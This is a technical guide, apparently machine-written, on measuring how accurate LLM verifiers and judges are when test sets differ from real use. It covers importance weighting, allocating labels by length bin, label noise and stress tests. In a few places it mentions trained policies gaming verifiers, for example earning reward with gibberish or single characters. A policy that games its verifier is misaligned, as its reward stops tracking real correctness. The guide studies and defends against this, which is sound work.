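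The classifier's high accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the style differs. If the test contains school mathematics and the users ask about code, the classifier can recognize the topic. The developer can control for topic by having the policy answer the test prompts, and for length by comparing passages of equal length. Even then, a stock opening phrase could make the two collections perfectly distinguishable without affecting the verifier.

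Low classifier accuracy does not prove safety, either. Suppose the only difference between evaluation and use is that one in 100 responses in use is a kind of gibberish the verifier accepts. Even the best possible classifier would be only 50.5% accurate.

The classifier can also help find what differs. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest inspecting the examples it is most confident about and the features it relies on. Lu and colleagues average its predictions over groups of similar cases and look for groups where the average is far from 50%. They compared two weeks of driving this way and found that one had more U-turns and more large vehicles cutting in.

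### Checking the test set for shortcuts

A different set of classifiers predicts whether a response is correct only from information that should not settle the question. One receives the token count, another receives counts of headings, bullet points, boxed answers and similar formatting, and a third receives the name of the model or person that wrote the response. If any classifier clearly outperforms always guessing the more common label on held-out responses, the test set contains a shortcut. The embedding classifier of Mahdavi and colleagues is a broader version of this check. The length classifier should be able to learn a range, since very short and very long responses may both tend to be wrong.

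For pairwise tests, the simplest check is to count how often the better response is the shorter one. A figure far from 50% in either direction suggests a length mismatch.

The developer should then find out whether the verifier relies on the shortcut. Suppose a length rule is right on 80% of test items, and a verifier with 90% overall accuracy is right on 97% of those items and 62% of the rest. The verifier may be using length, or the items on which the rule fails, such as long correct solutions, may be harder to judge. Changing the length of the solutions without changing their content would distinguish these explanations.

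### Accuracy by length bin

The next step is to compute accuracy within each length bin, separately for correct and incorrect responses. Small bins need confidence intervals. If the verifier is right on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ responses, the 95% Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

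The table gives invented counts for verifier A on 1,000 test responses. They agree with its accuracies of 95%, 80% and 60%.

| Length | Correct responses approved | 95% interval | Incorrect responses rejected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 543 of 560 (97%) | 95–98% | 217 of 240 (90%) | 86–94% |
| Medium | 66 of 75 (88%) | 79–94% | 54 of 75 (72%) | 61–81% |
| Long | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58–92% | 14 of 30 (47%) | 30–64% |

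A's main weakness is that it approves more than half of the incorrect long responses, which readers could not tell from its 60% accuracy alone. The drop from 88% to 80% on correct responses could easily be chance, because the test has only 20 correct long responses.

These two rates also help when the share of correct responses changes. Let $t$ and $f$ again be the approval rates for correct and incorrect responses, and let $v$ be the share of all responses in a bin that the verifier approves in use. If $t$ and $f$ stay the same, the share of correct responses in use is

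$$\pi = \frac{v - f}{t - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses this correction and finds that it remains unbiased when the share of correct responses changes, while several alternatives do not. The paper also lists length and style as factors that may affect a judge's verdicts, which is a reason to apply the correction within bins.

If A approves 60% of long responses in use, the formula gives an estimate that 25% of them are correct, compared with 40% in the test. A's accuracy on long responses would then be 55%. The estimate is sensitive to errors in $v$ because A's two approval rates, 80% and 53%, are close together. An error of 1 point in $v$ shifts the estimated share by almost 4 points.

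### Importance weighting

Importance weighting uses a mismatched test set to estimate accuracy in use. Each test response in bin $b$ receives the weight

$$w_b = \frac{p_b^{\text{use}}}{p_b^{\text{test}}}$$

and the estimate is the weighted share of right verdicts. The test set has 800 short, 150 medium and 50 long responses, while the shares in use are 10%, 30% and 60%. The weights are therefore 0.125, 2 and 12. For verifier A, the weighted accuracy is 69.5%, compared with 91.0% without weights.

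The correction makes the estimate less precise, since each long response now counts 96 times as much as a short one. The effective sample size is a rough measure of the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{7{,}812.5} = 128$$

The 95% interval widens from about 1.8 to 8.4 points on either side of the estimate, and the 50 long responses account for about 95% of the variance. Labelling about 120 random responses from actual use would match the wider interval without weights.

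Weighting also correctly puts B ahead of A. Their separate intervals overlap, but both verifiers judged the same responses, so estimating the difference directly is usually more precise. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) does this for language models by taking the difference between two models' results on each item.

Milder weights reduce the uncertainty but leave some of the bias. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes raising the weights to a power, and Lu and colleagues cap them. The table shows both methods applied to verifier A.

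| Weights | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval, either side | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 1.8 points | 1,000 |
| Square root of the full weights | 81.2% | 4.1 points | 446 |
| Full weights, capped at 5 | 74.6% | 6.0 points | 227 |
| Full weights | 69.5% | 8.4 points | 128 |

With square-root weights, the interval runs from about 77% to 85%, so it excludes the right answer.

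Lu and colleagues show that full weighting has a smaller expected squared error than no weighting if the squared bias it removes exceeds the variance it adds. For A, this holds if the bias is more than about 4 points, and the actual bias is 21.5 points. A developer whose test set is only slightly mismatched may get a smaller error without weighting.

In their road tests, Lu and colleagues weighted one period's data to estimate how often uncomfortable driving occurred in two later periods. The estimates were within 1% of the true rates. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, predicting a model's score on a new benchmark from its results on an old one. It also uses the spread of the weights to gauge how poorly the two benchmarks match.

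### Where weighting fails

If the test set has no long responses, their weight is 0.60 divided by zero. Leaving the bin out gives an estimate of 83.8%, but this is A's accuracy on only the 40% of responses that aren't long. Without data on the other 60%, A's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 33.5% to 93.5%, and no choice of weights can narrow that range. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives a medical version of the problem, in which a model will be used on a kind of patient that the labelled data could never include.

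The effective sample size doesn't reveal the gap. Deleting the 50 long responses raises it from 128 to 261, because the largest weights disappear.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran into a similar problem with real models in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They tried to estimate the quality of one policy's responses by weighting responses that another policy had already written. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the estimates ranked two policies correctly only 47% of the time. The policy that wrote the data had rarely produced responses typical of the other policies. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge gave the correct ranking 94% of the time.

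Weighting by length also assumes that accuracy within each bin is the same in use as in the test. In the earlier variant with an unfamiliar style, A's true accuracy in use is 63.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 69.5%. Binning by style or topic as well as length weakens the assumption but creates more small or empty bins.

Only labels from actual use can test the assumption. Landesberg and Narayan label a small sample from each new policy and check whether the calibrated judge's average error is zero. Their judge passed for three policies and failed for one they had deliberately made unhelpful. A developer can check a verifier similarly by labelling some deployed responses in each bin and comparing the verifier's accuracy on them with its test accuracy. Checking by bin matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average.

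### Adjusting for length by regression

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) also corrects for length, but it estimates what a policy's win rate against a baseline model would be if both models' responses were equally long. In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the two models' responses to 805 instructions, and the policy's score is its win rate. The correction is needed because the judge favors longer responses.

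They modelled the probability that the judge prefers the policy's response as

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $s$ is its standard deviation. The term $\theta$ represents the policy's general advantage over the baseline, and $\psi\gamma_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. After fitting the model to the judge's verdicts, they set $\Delta$ to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities.

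The baseline model's ordinary win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. With the adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Importance weighting estimates how accurate a verifier is at the response lengths it receives in use. The AlpacaEval adjustment estimates which policy a biased judge would prefer if the policies' responses were equally long, though they may never be. The adjustment can make the ranking of policies fairer, but it does not show whether the judge can find an error in a 20,000-token response.

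Regression also needs overlap. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the adjustment requires some long and some short responses from every policy, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. A fitted curve gives estimates for lengths absent from the data, but they depend on the curve's assumed shape. Dubois and colleagues showed the problem by cutting most of a GPT-4 model's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones near the baseline's length. The altered responses had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but an adjusted win rate of 25.9%. Penalizing large length effects in the fit reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

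### Coverage and settings

An accuracy figure also depends on how the developer configures the verifier and counts missing verdicts. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) reports a September 2026 audit of four rule-based checkers of mathematical answers. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a period, so any rejection of these was an error. The audit covers 307,420 verdicts, including some on answers deliberately made wrong.

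The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Xin scored each checker only on the forms it claims to handle, so these percentages come from somewhat different sets of answers. If every form is counted, the acceptance rates calculated from the published figures range from about 42% to 87%. Two settings of the same software library gave different results on 49.9% of the answers. Spaces and punctuation, such as a line break or a final period, caused 93% of the errors under the library's default setting.

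Xin also reports coverage, the share of inputs on which a verifier returns any verdict:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of verdicts returned}}{\text{number of inputs}}$$

One checker accepted 87.3% of the equivalent answers. Those were the only ones it returned a verdict on, so all its failures were crashes or timeouts. Another returned a verdict on every input but wrongly rejected 4.8%. The first checker needs to run reliably, while the second needs better rules for comparing answers.

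The checker that sometimes crashed also tolerated a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when it was smaller. The average acceptance rate of 16% would hide this threshold, just as average accuracy can hide a failure on long responses.

The audit doesn't measure how often real policies write answers in these forms, so it can't show how much their benchmark scores would change. Its checkers aren't learned verifiers, which have even more settings, including the prompt, score threshold, maximum input length and reasoning token limit. Xin recommends stating the verifier's version and settings and reporting coverage beside accuracy. Evaluations of an LLM judge should report coverage for each length bin, because a judge that runs out of tokens mainly on long responses can have high overall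 coverage in a test of short ones.

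## How can a test set be built to match, and when should it not match?

A developer can build a matched test set by sampling responses from the policy in use, spreading the labels across the response lengths that occur in the sample, and checking those labels carefully. This set gives the most direct estimate of a verifier's current accuracy. But it contains few rare failures and goes out of date when the policy changes, so it works best alongside a fixed set and a deliberately difficult one.

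### Sampling the responses

The prompts should be a random sample of those the policy receives in use. The policy should answer each prompt several times, under its usual instructions and token limit. The developer should store exactly the text that the verifier would receive.

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for choosing among mathematical proofs and removed proofs that were very short, clearly degenerate or cut off. Removing them saves labelling time, but a verifier in use has to judge such responses too. The policy that Huang and colleagues trained, for example, learned to earn its reward with single characters and gibberish.

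### Balancing correct and incorrect responses

The test set needs correct and incorrect responses to the same problems. Otherwise a verifier can do well by recognizing hard problems and rejecting every response to them.

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, found this problem in training data. They trained an LLM judge on solutions to competition problems, 16 per problem, all by one model. They left out every problem whose solutions were all right or all wrong, because these could teach the judge to tend to accept solutions to easy problems and reject solutions to hard ones. The judge's accuracy on AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training. Without the filter it was less accurate, and the gap grew as training continued. A test set with the same imbalance would reward the same habit, which is why Mahdavi and colleagues balanced their final-answer set.

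Leaving out one-sided problems makes a test set less representative, though, since a policy in use meets problems it always gets wrong. One solution is to keep two collections, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) do in *RGDT-Bench*. Their benchmark tests whether a response that applies written rules to a case, such as a contract, states all the required grounds for its decision. Six models wrote 86,784 responses. The researchers use the natural collection to estimate how often the grounds are incomplete. To compare verifiers, they use a subset balanced by generator, task and label, which they chose with length also in mind.

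A developer can combine the two collections to calculate a verifier's accuracy in use. For each length bin, the balanced subset gives the approval rates for correct and incorrect responses, and the natural sample gives the share of responses that are correct. Verifier A, from the invented example, would be 63% accurate on long responses in a balanced set, but 55% accurate in use if a quarter of the long responses there were correct. The approval rates may differ on problems that the policy always fails, so the developer should check those separately.

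### Dividing the labels among length bins

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 labels and wants to know A's overall accuracy in use. If $n_b$ labels go to bin $b$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\sum_b \left(p_b^{\text{use}}\right)^2 \frac{a_b(1-a_b)}{n_b}$$

The division that minimizes it, known as Neyman allocation, gives each bin labels in proportion to

$$p_b^{\text{use}} \sqrt{a_b(1-a_b)}$$

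A bin therefore gets more labels if it is common in use or if the verifier's verdicts there mix right and wrong. For A, with accuracies of 95%, 80% and 60%, the bins get about 5%, 28% and 67% of the labels.

| Division of 1,000 labels | Short | Medium | Long | 95% interval, either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the old test set | 800 | 150 | 50 | 8.37 points |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 3.42 points |
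| In proportion to use | 100 | 300 | 600 | 2.75 points |
| Neyman allocation | 50 | 275 | 675 | 2.70 points |

The old mix would need about 9,600 labels to reach the same precision as the last row. Dividing the labels in proportion to use is almost as good as the best division, and it doesn't require knowing A's accuracy in advance.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found the same pattern in a simulation with real answers. They estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, binning answers by the model's stated confidence instead of by length. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points under equal division, 2.46 under proportional division and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so equal division was worse than using no bins. Most answers fell into a few bins,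 and equal division put too many labels in the others.

Neyman allocation requires a guess at each bin's accuracy before labelling starts. The old test results can supply one, and a rough guess is enough. If A's accuracy on long responses were 50% instead of 60%, the shares would change by less than one percentage point. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses a judge's scores instead, assigning variance $s(1-s)$ to an item with an estimated probability $s$ of being correct. *TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the allocation as labels arrive.

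The best division for estimating overall accuracy can be a poor one for diagnosis. With only 50 short responses, perhaps 15 of them incorrect, the developer learns little about how often A approves incorrect short responses. Having at least about 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses per bin would keep the margin of error for each approval rate to at most about 10 points.

The intervals in the table also assume independent responses. Responses to the same problem tend to share errors, which reduces the effective sample size to

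$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of responses per problem and $\rho$ is the correlation between the verifier's errors on them. With $\rho = 0.2$, two responses to each of 500 problems widen the interval from 2.7 to 3.0 points. Ten responses to each of 100 problems widen it to 4.5 points. It is therefore better to label a few responses to many problems than many responses to a few.

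### The cost of labelling long responses

He et al. paid about $15 to label each reasoning trace in DeltaBench. At that price, labeling 675 long responses would cost about $10,000. Records of AI agents at work can take even longer to label. *TRAIL* (2025) reports 30 to 40 minutes to annotate one record, and about two hours including four rounds of checking.

Dividing each bin's share by the square root of its cost per label takes these costs into account. Suppose a medium response costs 4 times as much to label as a short one, and a long response 16 times as much. The shares become 14% short, 39% medium and 47% long. The same budget now buys about 1,290 labels instead of 1,000, but the interval only narrows from 2.7 to 2.6 points. High labelling costs are therefore a weak reason to test mainly on short responses.

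### Noisier labels on long responses

Labels on long texts can also be less reliable. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people had to find the step that caused a failure in agent records averaging 156 steps. Two annotators chose the same step in only 40.3% of comparisons, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Deciding whether a response is correct is easier, so these figures probably overstate the problem for most test sets. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement on the critical step of 0.91 for one set of records and 0.67 for another, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The records in the second set were longer but also contained more code.

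Noisy labels can create a false length effect. Suppose a verifier is truly 90% accurate at every length, but the labels are 98% accurate on short responses and 85% accurate on long ones. If the verifier's errors are independent of the label errors, its measured accuracy is 88% on short responses and 78% on long ones.

Having two people label each response makes it possible to estimate the noise. If each label is right with probability $h$ and the two people's errors are independent, they agree with probability $g = h^2 + (1-h)^2$, which gives

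$$h = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2g-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 74.5% on long responses then implies that the labels are 85% accurate. If annotators tend to miss the same subtle errors, the formula overestimates the labels' accuracy.

Label noise can also depend on which model wrote the response. Zhao and colleagues had three legal experts check 720 of their automatic labels, and the experts agreed with 87% of them. Agreement was highest, at 99%, for responses from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only 80% for those from gpt-oss-20B. If the experts were right, even a perfect verifier would appear 19 points less accurate on gpt-oss-20B's responses than on the DeepSeek model's.

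### Using language models to label

A second language model acting as a judge can label far more responses than people can, but correcting for its errors also requires human labels. Choi and colleagues calculated when using a judge reduces the human work. It did so for only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and judged model on text questions, and for none on questions with images, even under assumptions that favored the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet correcting for its errors would have taken four times as many human labels as having people label a random sample directly. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge could be right about most of them even if it was poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

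Yang and colleagues used agreement between models to label training data. They collected five verdicts on each proof from three language models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 slices, each a combination of problem source, prompting method and generator. They accepted 18 slices, in which the models' labels matched human ones 94.3% of the time on average. The check took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling the whole training set by hand.

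This procedure would make a test set too easy. GPT-5-mini gave one of the five verdicts, so it would score about 94% against human labels on the proofs the procedure kept. It scored 74.6% on the researchers' actual test set, which has human labels and includes proofs the models disagreed on. The check also rejected 7 of the 11 slices in which a model had filled in hidden steps of a proof, but only 5 of the other 19. The paper describes errors in filled-in proofs as harder to notice, so a test set built this way would lose many of the subtle errors.

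### Holding out problems and sources

Related problems should all go in the verifier's training data or all in the test set. Before splitting the data, Zhao and colleagues group cases that share a document or closely resemble each other. Their 90 test cases form 76 such groups.

Holding out whole sources can expose a verifier that has learned the habits of one collection. Yang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter judge trained on the Open Proof Corpus on their own proofs as well:

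| Judge (8 billion parameters) | Open Proof Corpus | Yang and colleagues' test set |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Trained on the Open Proof Corpus | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| Trained on Yang and colleagues' data | 75.7% | 76.8% |

Training on the corpus raised accuracy by 11 points on the corpus's own test set and lowered it by 7 on the second test set, so at least part of the gain was specific to the corpus. The second set has only 238 proofs and comes from the developers of the competing judge. Still, the result shows how a test set from the same source as the training data can overstate a verifier's accuracy.

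Whether to hold out a generator depends on what the test is meant to predict. If the verifier was trained on the current policy's responses and will keep judging that policy, the matched set should include that policy's responses to new problems. To predict how well the verifier will work after the next policy replaces the current one, the developer should test on responses from a generator that isn't in the verifier's training data.

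Yang and colleagues also measured how much variety in the training data helped their judge. Removing the varied prompting methods lowered its accuracy by 6.9 points, using fewer problem sources lowered it by 3.9, and using fewer generators lowered it by 2.7. Each change also removed more than half the data, so the reduced variety may not explain the whole loss.

Their training method corrects a length bias too, but in the judge's own written reasoning and not in its treatment of long proofs. If the judge writes $G$ verdicts on a proof and verdict $i$ has $L_i$ tokens, each of its tokens gets the weight

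$$w_i = \eta\,\frac{1}{G L_i} + (1-\eta)\,\frac{1}{\sum_j L_j}, \qquad \eta = 0.6$$

The first part gives every verdict the same total weight, and the second gives every token the same weight. Used alone, the first part reinforced brief, superficial approvals until the judge wrote almost no reasoning, while the second made its output grow longer and longer. For two verdicts of 500 and 5,000 tokens, the combination gives the longer one 66% of the total weight, compared with 50% under the first part alone and 91% under the second alone.

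### Auditing verdicts on real output

A developer who has a verifier running can sample its verdicts and have people check them. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, did this for verifiers that check counterexamples to false theorems. They sampled 177 counterexamples written by their trained models, and a human check confirmed 99 of the verifiers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections.

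These verifiers are Python programs, not learned models, so the result doesn't show how accurate a reward model or LLM judge would be. But the method also applies to learned verifiers. The researchers considered judging the programs' source code but found this slow and subjective, because many programs use shortcuts that are incomplete in theory and correct on the cases that arise. A learned verifier has no readable rules, so checking its decisions is even more important.

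The audit is small, and one of the researchers did all the checking. It found 2 errors among 101 acceptances, which gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 6.9% for the share of acceptances that are wrong.

An audit of this kind samples by verdict, so it measures separately how often approvals and rejections are right. To get overall accuracy, the developer must weight the two figures by how often the verifier approves and rejects in use. The weighting hardly matters when both figures are near 97%, but it would matter for a verifier whose rejections are much more reliable than its approvals.

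### Breaking the link between length and correctness

A matched set reproduces the patterns in the policy's responses, including any link between length and correctness. The "accept if short" rule therefore scores as well on a perfectly matched set as it does in use. That score is accurate only as long as the policy's correct responses remain shorter than its incorrect ones.

To test whether a verifier judges responses by their length, the developer can pair each correct response with an incorrect response of about the same length, both to the same problem. This may require many more samples from the policy, because its incorrect responses are often much longer than its correct ones.

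Padding the short responses or cutting the long ones is easier, but it produces text that the policy would not write. Cutting can also remove the error or the answer. Even a careful rewrite can change the result a lot. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite their test proofs in three styles while keeping the logical structure. Their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 76.8% on the original proofs, 68.5% in textbook style, 67.5% in the style of a research article and 58.2% in the terse style of a mathematics forum. They call the judge robust because it still beat the untrained model in every style, but its lead shrank from 5.2 points on the original proofs to between 1.5 and 3.3 on the rewrites. Some of the drop may come from rewrites that added errors or left out necessary steps, which would make the original labels wrong for those proofs.

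### When the policy changes

A test set matched to a policy's first responses can go out of date within a single training run, because response lengths change. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that policies trained on legal and financial questions wrote about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens per response at the start and about 4,900 at the end, close to the limit of 5,000. By then, between 35% and 96% of responses were cut off. In another run, the average fell from 808 tokens to about one token within 40 steps.

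Refreshing the set solves this but makes scores from different dates hard to compare. The developer can make them comparable by keeping the old verifier and running it on each new set, much as Singh and colleagues compared old and retrained judges on the same responses. Suppose the old verifier scored 85% on January's set and a new one scores 83% on June's. If the old one scores 79% on June's set, the new one is 4 points better on current responses, and the test has become harder. Old labels also remain useful as long as old and new response lengths overlap, because importance weighting can adjust them.

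### Rare failures

If one response in 1,000 has a certain flaw, a random sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A larger matched set would reduce that chance, but collecting or constructing the rare cases for a separate stress test is usually better because it takes less work.

*ReasoningLens* (2026) takes this approach to long reasoning traces. Most natural errors in these traces are of a few types, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 insert other types into error-free traces. The inserted errors may reflect GPT-5.4's style, and a verifier could learn to detect that style instead of the errors. A stress test can also include empty responses, responses near the token limit and tricks that fooled earlier verifiers.

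Scores on a stress test depend heavily on how its builders chose the cases. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called *VerifyBench*, which is separate from Li and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. Its standard version has one correct and one incorrect response to each of 1,000 questions. For the hard version, they selected responses on which five strong judges had split three to two, and people then labelled them. Of the hard version's 1,000 responses, 709 are wrong.

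GPT-4o scored 93.2% on the standard version and 72.6% on the hard one, barely above the 70.9% that rejecting every response would score. A rule-based checker rose from 67.0% to 76.0%. A set of mostly incorrect responses favors verifiers that reject a lot, so these scores don't show that the checker is better in general. The selection also put the five judges at a disadvantage, because at least two of them had misjudged each selected response. Their average accuracy during selection therefore could not exceed 60%. It is 61% in the published results, while gpt-oss-120b, which took no part in the selection, scored 87.9%.

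### Keeping three test sets

No single set can be current, unchanging and full of rare cases, so the practical answer to these objections is to keep three.

| Test set | Contents | Use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched set | Recent responses from the policy in use | Estimating current accuracy and setting thresholds | Needs new labels whenever the policy changes |
| Fixed set | The same responses every time | Comparing verifiers over months or years | Becomes less relevant, and may leak into training data |
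| Stress test | Rare lengths and styles, subtle errors, known tricks | Finding specific weaknesses | Cannot show how often they occur in use |

The developer should report the three scores separately, because an average would depend on the arbitrary sizes of the sets. If two verifiers are equally accurate on the matched set, the developer can use the stress test to choose between them, especially if a policy will train on the verdicts.

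Developers can also use failures in the stress test to decide what to look for when the verifier is in use. If it approves gibberish in the test, they can search the policy's recent responses for gibberish and add any they find to the next matched set. If the share of gibberish rises from one training checkpoint to the next, that would suggest the policy has begun to exploit the weakness.
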